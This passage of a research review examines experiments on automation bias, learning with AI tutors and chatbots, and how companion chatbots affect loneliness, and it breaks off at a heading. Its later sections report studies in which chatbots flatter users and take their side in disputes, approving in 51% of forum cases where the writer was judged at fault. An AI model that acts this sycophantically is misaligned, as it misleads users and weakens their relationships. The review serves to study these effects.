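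In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 238 people could choose to consult GPT-4o, and 121 worked alone. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one.

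People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but they consulted the chatbot on only about half the puzzles, so the loss per consultation was probably nearer 27 points. Even so, a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised the average score from about 46% to 51%.

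In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026), 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They saw the verdicts of an image-recognition program, which was right about 10 of each person's 12 photographs. Some people also saw a written explanation of each verdict from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the program was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Among people who saw only the verdict and the program's confidence level, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the program was right and fell by 14.6 points when it was wrong.

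All these language models are well behind those in use in late 2026. In Chanda and colleagues' tests on questions from recent skin-disease case reports, Llama 4 answered 51.3% correctly without looking anything up, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released only four months later, answered 77.1%. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the experiments are a poor guide to how often people now receive bad advice. They are better evidence of how people respond to it, particularly where the researchers planted the errors. But a newer model might also defend a wrong answer more persuasively, in which case people would accept bad advice more readily than these results suggest.

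### What makes people more or less likely to follow bad advice

Experience helps people resist wrong AI advice, but the very experienced radiologists still accepted some of it. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph, and found that wrong AI predictions barely affected them. This is weaker evidence of resistance because the physicians' first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, which left few correct answers for wrong advice to change. The comparison with 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more in the same task, is a better test of whether experience helps.

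An AI's explanations can help or mislead, depending on whether the reader can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment using questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only an AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its written reasoning scored 72.5%, more than the AI's own 60%. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find the flaw in a bad argument. Someone without medical training who reads that a mole has an irregular border cannot easily judge whether this is true or what it implies. Even with the LSAT explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

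Professionals may also fail to notice a flawed explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

In the LSAT experiment, people who were shown how confident the AI was, as estimated probabilities, scored 47.0%, no better than those who saw only its answers. Access to AI can also distort people's confidence in themselves. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, against 65% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

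The evidence on workload is mixed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip checking when they have a lot to think about. But time pressure did not make bad advice more persuasive in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). In that experiment, pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of 560 assessments, with or without time pressure, though their estimates were further off when they had to hurry. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit likewise lowered scores without clearly changing how often people followed the chatbot. Difficulty of checking may matter more than haste, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when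 an AI's output is harder to verify.

Making people accountable has not worked well as a remedy. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would have to answer for their performance in a simulator, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. In Skitka's student experiments, pairs made as many errors as students working alone, even though both members had to monitor the instruments.

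Shaw and Nave had more success with money and feedback. In their third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. The experiment did not test payment and feedback separately. Outside a laboratory, people rarely get such quick feedback. A doctor, for example, may wait months to learn that a diagnosis was wrong, or may never find out.

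### When people ignore good advice

Other experiments find that people give machine advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average, whereas more information about the patient did help. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. But a radiologist and a program that examine the same X-ray share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A revised version of August 2026 reports the same findings.

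Language models have had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI improved physicians' performance, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

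Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that about 75% of studies on the topic had found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Experience helps radiologists reject bad suggestions, but it may also make them more likely to reject good ones.

The same people can both ignore good advice and follow bad advice, as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physicians failed to adopt the correct answer in 61 of them. In another 48 the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physicians gave up their correct answer in 17. They therefore missed more than three times as many correct answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice, mainly because CORA was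 usually right when they disagreed. An employer who looked only at these totals would want the physicians to trust the AI more.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to weigh AI advice properly, most cases are best assigned to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than both. This could raise accuracy, but no human would read the cases assigned to the AI. A hospital could adopt this arrangement for good medical reasons and still lose its means of noticing the AI's mistakes.

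### Does more accurate AI solve the problem?

An aid can help people on average without being very accurate. If people kept responding to right and wrong advice as they did in these experiments, the puzzle chatbot would raise scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. The threshold is about 61% for the skin program with written explanations and 80% for the cockpit aid. It is higher where people do better alone, since they have more correct answers to lose. Many current systems exceed these thresholds on tasks that suit them, so people will often do better overall with an aid despite automation bias.

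Greater accuracy also reduces the harm from each person's reliance. The table shows what happens over 1,000 X-rays as the program improves, again assuming a doctor who is right 80% of the time and independent errors.

| Program's accuracy | Disagreements with the doctor | Program errors the doctor would have avoided | Disagreements per avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 260 | 80 | about 3 |
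| 95% | 230 | 40 | about 6 |
| 99% | 206 | 8 | about 26 |
| 99.9% | 201 | 0.8 | about 250 |

When the program's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, avoidable errors fall sharply, but the number of disagreements hardly changes because most come from the doctor's own mistakes. At 90% accuracy, a doctor who investigates every disagreement finds a program error about one time in three. At 99%, the doctor finds one only one time in 26, and a manager could reasonably call the investigations a waste of time. More accurate AI therefore makes automation bias less harmful per case, but it also makes the AI's remaining errors harder to notice.

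None of these experiments tested advice that was wrong only 1% of the time. The cockpit aid failed in 12% of events, the skin program misjudged a sixth of the photographs, and other researchers planted errors in 30% to 50% of the advice. If Bainbridge's argument about monitoring is right, people might be even less watchful when errors are rare, but these results cannot confirm that.

The total harm also depends on how much work people hand over. If accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and a hospital responds by sending ten times as many X-rays through the program, it will still have 80 avoidable errors. It may also be unable to count them, because once doctors stop forming their own opinion before accepting the program's answer, the hospital has no record of the disagreements that would reveal the errors.

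## Experiments on learning and skill

Someone who can't do a task unaided will struggle to notice when a machine does it badly, and people usually learn a task by practising it. Researchers have therefore tested how much people learn when they practise with AI. They randomly assign people to practise with or without it, then give everyone the same test without AI.

Scores from practice with AI don't show how much a student has learned, because a student who copies ten correct answers from a chatbot gets full marks and may have learned nothing. A fall in one group's scores when the AI is taken away is not evidence of harm either, because almost anyone does worse after losing good help. AI has harmed learning only if people who practised with it do worse on a test without AI than people who practised without it.

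### High-school mathematics in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports this kind of trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

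The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran GPT-4. A third set had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had given GPT Tutor the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
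|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The scores for the two AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the researchers' estimate of the difference. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points out of 100. The margin of error on that loss runs from about 1 point to 10, so the harm is fairly clear but its size is not. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no measurable difference to exam scores, so its safeguards prevented the harm but did not produce extra learning.

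Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives two possible explanations for the loss. GPT Base may have taught students wrong methods, since it answered correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" Alternatively, students may have used it as a "crutch" and copied its answers without thinking. Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because GPT Base's logical errors on a practice problem did not clearly lower scores on the matching exam question.

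Their own figures leave some doubt about the "crutch" explanation. For practice problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated loss on the matching exam question was 3.5 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Whether any harm came from the chatbot's errors or from copying matters more now than it did in 2023, because current models rarely get school mathematics wrong. A more accurate chatbot would remove any harm caused by errors but make copying more tempting.

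The trial also cannot show which safeguard worked, because GPT Tutor both had the correct answers and withheld them. Students sat each exam straight after practising, so the 17% measures how much less they learned of that day's topic. Park and colleagues wrongly treated it as a rate of forgetting.

### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether working adults also learn less when they use AI. In the trial, run at the AI company Anthropic, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to do two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Everyone could read instructions and search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct solutions. Afterwards, they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

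People who had the assistant scored 50% on average, and those who did not scored 67%, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had to deal with more faults during the tasks, typically three rather than one. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, although everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

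Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
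| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for faults | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, similar to people without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. This doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or knowledgeable to begin with. Mental effort seemed to matter more than activity, since people who typed out the assistant's code by hand learned no more than people who pasted it.

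Participants also had little reason to learn, because the researchers asked them to finish as fast as possible and paid everyone the same fee. A programmer who expected to use Trio at work for the next year might have read the generated code more carefully. Several of the AI users said afterwards that they wished they had read it more carefully.

### Giving up sooner

A person who gets stuck without AI can still learn by persisting. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI briefly makes people more likely to give up. In three online experiments with a total of 1,222 people, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the correct answers. The researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. All participants could skip problems without penalty, and the researchers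 counted skipping as giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping became small enough to be due to chance. The difference in skipping reappeared in the reading experiment.

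In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked without AI, they solved 65% of the problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. All these groups had done about equally well on the opening test, so a difference in ability is less likely to explain the gap, though a difference in motivation still could.

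Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. The explanation may be simpler, since people with AI had practiced less and some may have been annoyed to lose it. Participants earned the same few dollars whether they tried a problem or skipped it, so their skipping is weak evidence of whether a student would abandon a difficult course.

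Participants in online experiments may also cheat. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and the researchers moved to a platform where they could record screens. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help. If some people in the comparison group used their own chatbots until the end, the true gap would be smaller than reported.

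### Essays and brain activity

The most widely publicised study in this area is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. They recorded the writers' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity across brain networks involved in memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

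Most of those recordings come from people who were using ChatGPT at the time. Someone who has handed over much of the writing should show less of the brain activity that goes with writing, so lower activity during use is not evidence of lasting change. The evidence for a lasting effect comes from a final session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had worked unaided wrote with it. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part, and splitting them into two groups left too few in each to support a general claim.

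In a published comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise its sample size, EEG analysis and inconsistent reporting of results, and say that its analyses would be hard to reproduce. The finding about recall is easier to believe. It does not depend on the EEG data, and people remember less of a text that they did not compose. This matters more if the purpose was to learn something than if it was just to produce the essay.

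### Trials in which AI improved learning

An ordinary chatbot does not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and most of them used ChatGPT. In a test without AI straight afterwards, the group that had been allowed AI scored 6.7 points higher than the other group, which scored 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and their unaided essays were clearer and more relevant.

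Students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain up to a third of their initial gain. Gains were smallest among the students with the lowest grades, so even a helpful tool could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

How students used the AI seemed to matter here too. About half the users worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while about a third had it do the work. On the first day, the students who had it do the work wrote much better essays than students without AI, but a week later their essays were no better. As in the coding trial, though, students chose how to use it.

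Other successful trials used AI set up for teaching. At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a physics class taught by active learning, in which students solve problems in class instead of just listening. The students learned more with the tutor, and in less time. Active learning usually works better than lectures, so this was a demanding comparison. But the researchers had designed the tutor for those lessons and given it worked solutions, so the result is weak evidence of what students would learn from a chatbot they opened themselves.

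In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied after-school English sessions in which teachers guided students in using Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot. Contractor and Reyes report gains of 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations for this trial and another with teacher-guided practice. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.2 moves an average student past about 8% of the others.) The comparison students in Nigeria did not attend extra sessions, so part of the gain may come from more hours of English with a teacher. The result can therefore help a school decide whether to buy the whole programme, but it does not show whether adding a chatbot to existing lessons would help.

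AI can also help people learn without a conversation. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people practised mathematics with or without written help. Those who read help from ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those with no help by 1.85%. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance.

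Contractor and Reyes compare their own result with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, while GPT Base in Turkey produced a loss of 0.19. The average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular tool, because it combines chatbots that give answers with tutors that don't.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between the studies is whether learners still did the practice themselves. GPT Tutor and the Harvard tutor made students work through the steps, and teachers supervised the sessions in Nigeria. GPT Base and the assistant in the coding trial would do the whole task on request. This difference fits most of the results, but not Contractor and Reyes's, since their students could also ask ChatGPT to write the entire essay.

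How people used the time AI saved them may explain that exception. The Middlebury students had a fixed period in which to learn and knew that a test would follow, with better scores earning more tickets in a cash lottery. Those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, so the AI freed time for study. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were told to hurry, and any time they saved let them finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside the laboratory often use AI to finish early, in which case they may not learn more overall even if they learn more per minute.

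The kind of knowledge being learned probably matters too. A clear explanation can teach someone what carbon capture is, but it helps much less with learning to solve equations or find faults in code, where people improve by making attempts and correcting them. The Turkish and coding trials tested skills like these, while the Middlebury tests mostly covered facts and concepts.

### From one lost lesson to never-skilling

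These trials are good evidence that people can learn less from a session if AI does the practice for them. Never-skilling is a much larger claim, because it concerns a newcomer's whole training. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* presents the coding trial as the sharpest evidence for it. But 29 of the trial's 52 participants had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had less than four years, although Anthropic described them as mostly junior. The trial showed that programmers learned less about one library in about half an hour with AI. Nobody followed junior programmers for long enough to see whether they eventually learned to find faults.

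Small losses in learning could add up or fade. A student who skips the thinking in one lesson may catch up when the teacher returns to the topic or an exam approaches. But mathematics is cumulative, and Liu and colleagues point out that someone who never masters fractions will be unable to learn algebra. Tests after a delay would help to settle this, but few researchers have run them, and no trial described here lasted for years. Contractor and Reyes found that most of the benefit lasted a week. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had studied with AI showed lasting losses.

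The trials provide even less evidence about established experts. They all tested how well people learned new material or how they performed after a few minutes of help. An expert who stops practising may take months or years to lose a skill, and the evidence on this comes mainly from observational studies. In one Polish study, endoscopists working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after AI came into use than they had before.

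The AI in most of these trials was also much weaker than today's. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but both versions needed a user to ask for each step. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents, which can complete a whole programming task from one instruction. Some of their participants spent minutes working out what to ask, and that effort may have taught them something.

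### The comparison with calculators

Losing these skills may not matter if AI makes them unnecessary. Calculators are the usual example, since people now do less arithmetic by hand and few regard this as a disaster. Calculators also did little damage to the underlying skill. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally became slightly better at pencil-and-paper mathematics. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, where sustained use seemed to harm basic skills. This fits the idea that a tool does the most harm while people are still learning the skill it replaces.

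Park and colleagues also place calculators in a safe range, because international mathematics scores have fallen only slightly since 2003. This evidence is weak because calculators had already been common for decades by 2003.

The comparison between chatbots and calculators has limits, even if calculators are harmless. A calculator performs one step, and its user must still decide which numbers to enter and whether the answer is plausible. A chatbot can take the problem as written and return a finished solution, so the user can skip those decisions as well as the arithmetic. Bastani and colleagues add that calculators are reliable, whereas GPT-4 often gave wrong answers that students failed to catch. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they can also do more of a student's work. Schools also made calculators fairly safe by teaching arithmetic first and holding some exams without them, and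 they have had much less time to make such rules for AI.

No experiment on learning can show which skills people will need in ten years. If AI writes all the code that uses Trio, few people will need to know its commands. The ability to find faults is harder to give up, because people need it to check the AI's work. It was also the skill at which the programmers with AI did worst. Even that skill might become unnecessary if a second AI system could reliably check the first. People would then have to decide whether to accept that nobody could check the second.

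## Experiments on companionship and personal advice

People learn to get along with others by practice, such as sitting through a friend's dull story, apologising after a quarrel, or asking for help when they might be refused. Someone who takes their troubles to a chatbot instead may get less of this practice, and there are two rival hypotheses about how that affects them.

Under the displacement hypothesis, time and emotional effort move from people to AI, which weakens the habits that relationships need. For example, a man who used to phone his sister after a bad day tells a chatbot about it instead, and after a few months it feels awkward to phone her. Under the support hypothesis, AI relieves loneliness or gives people practice that carries over to their relationships. The same man might use the chatbot to work out what is bothering him and then have a better conversation with his sister.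 Some people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) credited AI with improving their relationships and used it less once they had learned to manage without it.

Which of these hypotheses is right matters for gradual disempowerment because people usually have to act together to win back influence over an institution. That link is indirect, though, and none of the experiments below measured it.

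A fall in loneliness is also compatible with both hypotheses. Loneliness pushes people to seek company, so a chatbot that relieves it could remove a reason to see friends. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers have to track changes in people's other relationships.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion chatbot

Companion chatbots, such as Replika, are apps designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned people to different 15-minute activities and measured their loneliness just before and after.

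| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with a human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as the stranger did, and more than people had expected. It ran on a version of GPT-3, which is far less capable than current models. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly over a confusing question about the procedure. The results held when the researchers included those people.

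A larger problem is that the researchers tracked the effect only briefly. In this experiment, they measured loneliness only once after the chat. In another, they followed people for seven days and again found that the chatbot reduced loneliness, but loneliness also fell in the control group.

A two-week trial in Canada had a less favourable result. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li studied 296 first-semester university students. Each day they texted another first-year student chosen at random, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a short journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal.

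These findings can both be true. A pleasant chat may lift someone's mood for an hour without making them less lonely the following week, whereas a fellow student may become a friend or introduce them to others. But the comparison may have favoured the human partners. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the paired students had first met briefly in person, and it is unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

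### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In a longer trial at MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 adults were asked to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

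The researchers used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness, time and contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it), and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life).

The differences between the assigned conditions were tiny. On a scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice ended up about 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who used text, and slightly less dependent. People assigned personal conversations ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but a little less dependent.

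Fang and colleagues adjusted even these figures for the time each person spent chatting, so the figures don't show the effect of random assignment alone. The assigned mode affected chatting time, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. If the expressive voice drew people into longer chats and longer chats made them lonelier, the adjustment would hide that harm.

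Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started with similar scores. This result fits displacement best, but participants chose how much to chat, so chatting may not have caused the differences. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, would probably have felt lonelier and also chatted more. 404 Media reported that in a survey by Folk and Dunn, heavier chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and loneliness predicted later chatbot use.

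Over the whole trial, participants became slightly less lonely and had slightly less contact with other people. This is what we would expect if the chatbot made people less lonely and they then made less effort to see friends. But every participant used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the time of year.

### Larger trials and null results

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether a chatbot that tries to form a relationship with its user does more harm than one that does not (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five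 to ten minutes every weekday.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health or on social health, a measure that combined loneliness and social connection. The estimated gain in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10, so warmth itself is unlikely to have caused much harm over a month.

The warmer versions did increase attachment. People who used them felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points out of 100. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that warmth produced one extra case of this for every 23 people.

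In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people used a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on relationships. However, the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. The chatbot may have encouraged them to be sociable, or it may have left them wanting something it could not provide.

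*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) provides some backing for the support hypothesis. It reports a trial at several universities of Flourish, an AI app built to support wellbeing. Students with access to the app became slightly less lonely and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging, but few would have noticed changes this small.

These results count against the idea that a few minutes a day with a chatbot quickly damages an ordinary person's social life. They are much weaker evidence about people who use companions for hours, since five or ten minutes a day takes little time away from other people. Researchers also cannot ethically assign lonely people to hours of daily use for a year to see whether it harms them.

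### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot could affect people's relationships through its advice, even if they spent little time using it. Advice about a quarrel is especially prone to sycophancy because the chatbot is given only one side's account.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often AI models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but eleven models available in 2025 approved of the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

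They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to approve or disapprove. All participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how the ratings of people who received approval differed from those of people who received disapproval.

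| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's supposed source varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people already knew the history and had their own opinion of it. A friendlier tone made no difference to these ratings. It also didn't matter whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a person, although they trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it. Labeling advice as AI-generated may therefore offer little protection.

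Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. After disapproval, 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after approval. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody received the messages.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral group. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), quotes the harsh chatbot's instruction to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from this chatbot making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition is hard to construct because people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

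It is also unclear whether the people with real conflicts should have apologised. The forum's users had at least judged the imagined disputes, but nobody heard the other side of the real ones. Someone who decides not to make up with a bullying friend may be right.

### Flattery over three weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added the missing neutral chatbot for comparison. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. Many of these involved a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

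People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and felt about equally well understood by them. The sycophantic group seems to have been less satisfied because other people compared less favorably with the AI. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 for users of the sycophantic one.

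This is the most direct experimental evidence for displacement, though the displacement was mild. People kept seeing their friends but enjoyed it slightly less. The group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so the result compares two kinds of AI and cannot show whether people would have been happier without either.

Another of their experiments suggests how displacement could begin. People who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed it enough. Both effects were small.

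Ibrahim and colleagues also tested 1,099 people on conflicts. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than the neutral one did. This weakens the case that flattery turns users against others. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the new finding makes it more likely that the disapproving chatbot accounts for part of the earlier gap.

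In a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had access to previous conversations, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had neither. By the end, people felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except those whose chatbot had a profile. The researchers suggest that a chatbot using a profile seems more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend. This is a guess, and it does not easily explain the drop among people whose chatbot had no information about them. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers cannot be sure that the conversations caused the drop.

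### Why developers might keep agreeable models

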